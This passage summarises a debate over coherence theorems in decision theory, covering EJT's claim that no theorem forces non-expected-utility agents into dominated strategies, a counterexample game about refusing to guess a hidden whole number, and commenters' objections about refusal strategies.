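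One commenter objected that the theorems are obviously relevant to coherence, since each shows that any agent following certain principles must have a certain property. The commenter compared denying that they are coherence theorems to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. EJT replied that they count as coherence theorems on this looser definition but still don't show that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least some situation. His reply seems right, because an agent that rejects one of the principles can accept every theorem built on it.

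### A game that is safe to refuse

*Let's look for coherence theorems* tries to state the missing theorem precisely. In a game that may go on for ever, a player receives information each turn about a hidden state of the world and chooses an action. The player may be able to rank only some of the outcomes. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every hidden state and better in at least one. The conjecture is that a strategy is dominated unless it maximises expected utility for some prior and some utility function that respects the ranking.

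The essay then gives a counterexample. The hidden state is a whole number. The player can refuse to play, which changes nothing, or she can choose a number by counting up one step per turn and stopping when she likes. If her number matches the hidden one, she ends up worse off than if she had refused, and otherwise she ends up better off.

Refusing isn't dominated, because any number she might choose loses in one possible state. But no expected-utility maximiser refuses. Suppose winning has utility 1, losing has utility −1,000,000 and refusing has utility 0. Playing then has higher expected utility than refusing if she picks a number whose probability is below 1 in 1,000,001. The first 1,000,002 numbers must include one, since their probabilities would otherwise add up to more than 1. The same reasoning works however bad losing is, as long as its utility is finite.

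According to the essay, the complete class theorem shows that the conjecture does hold for single-turn games. This presumably requires a finite number of options, because a player who could name any whole number in one turn would face the same problem. The essay leaves the question open for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

A commenter thinks that avoiding dominance is too weak a standard, because a strategy can meet it by refusing every bet it could lose, however good the odds. Another raises the same worry about EJT's policy, under which someone who turns down her first suitor and finds all the later ones worse would have to refuse them too. She ends up single, but her strategy isn't dominated if she has no preference between being single and any of the marriages. *Let's look for coherence theorems* grants that a stricter standard might be interesting but questions whether anyone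 could state one without circularity. A standard that penalises refusing good odds assumes that the player has probabilities, which the theorem was supposed to prove.
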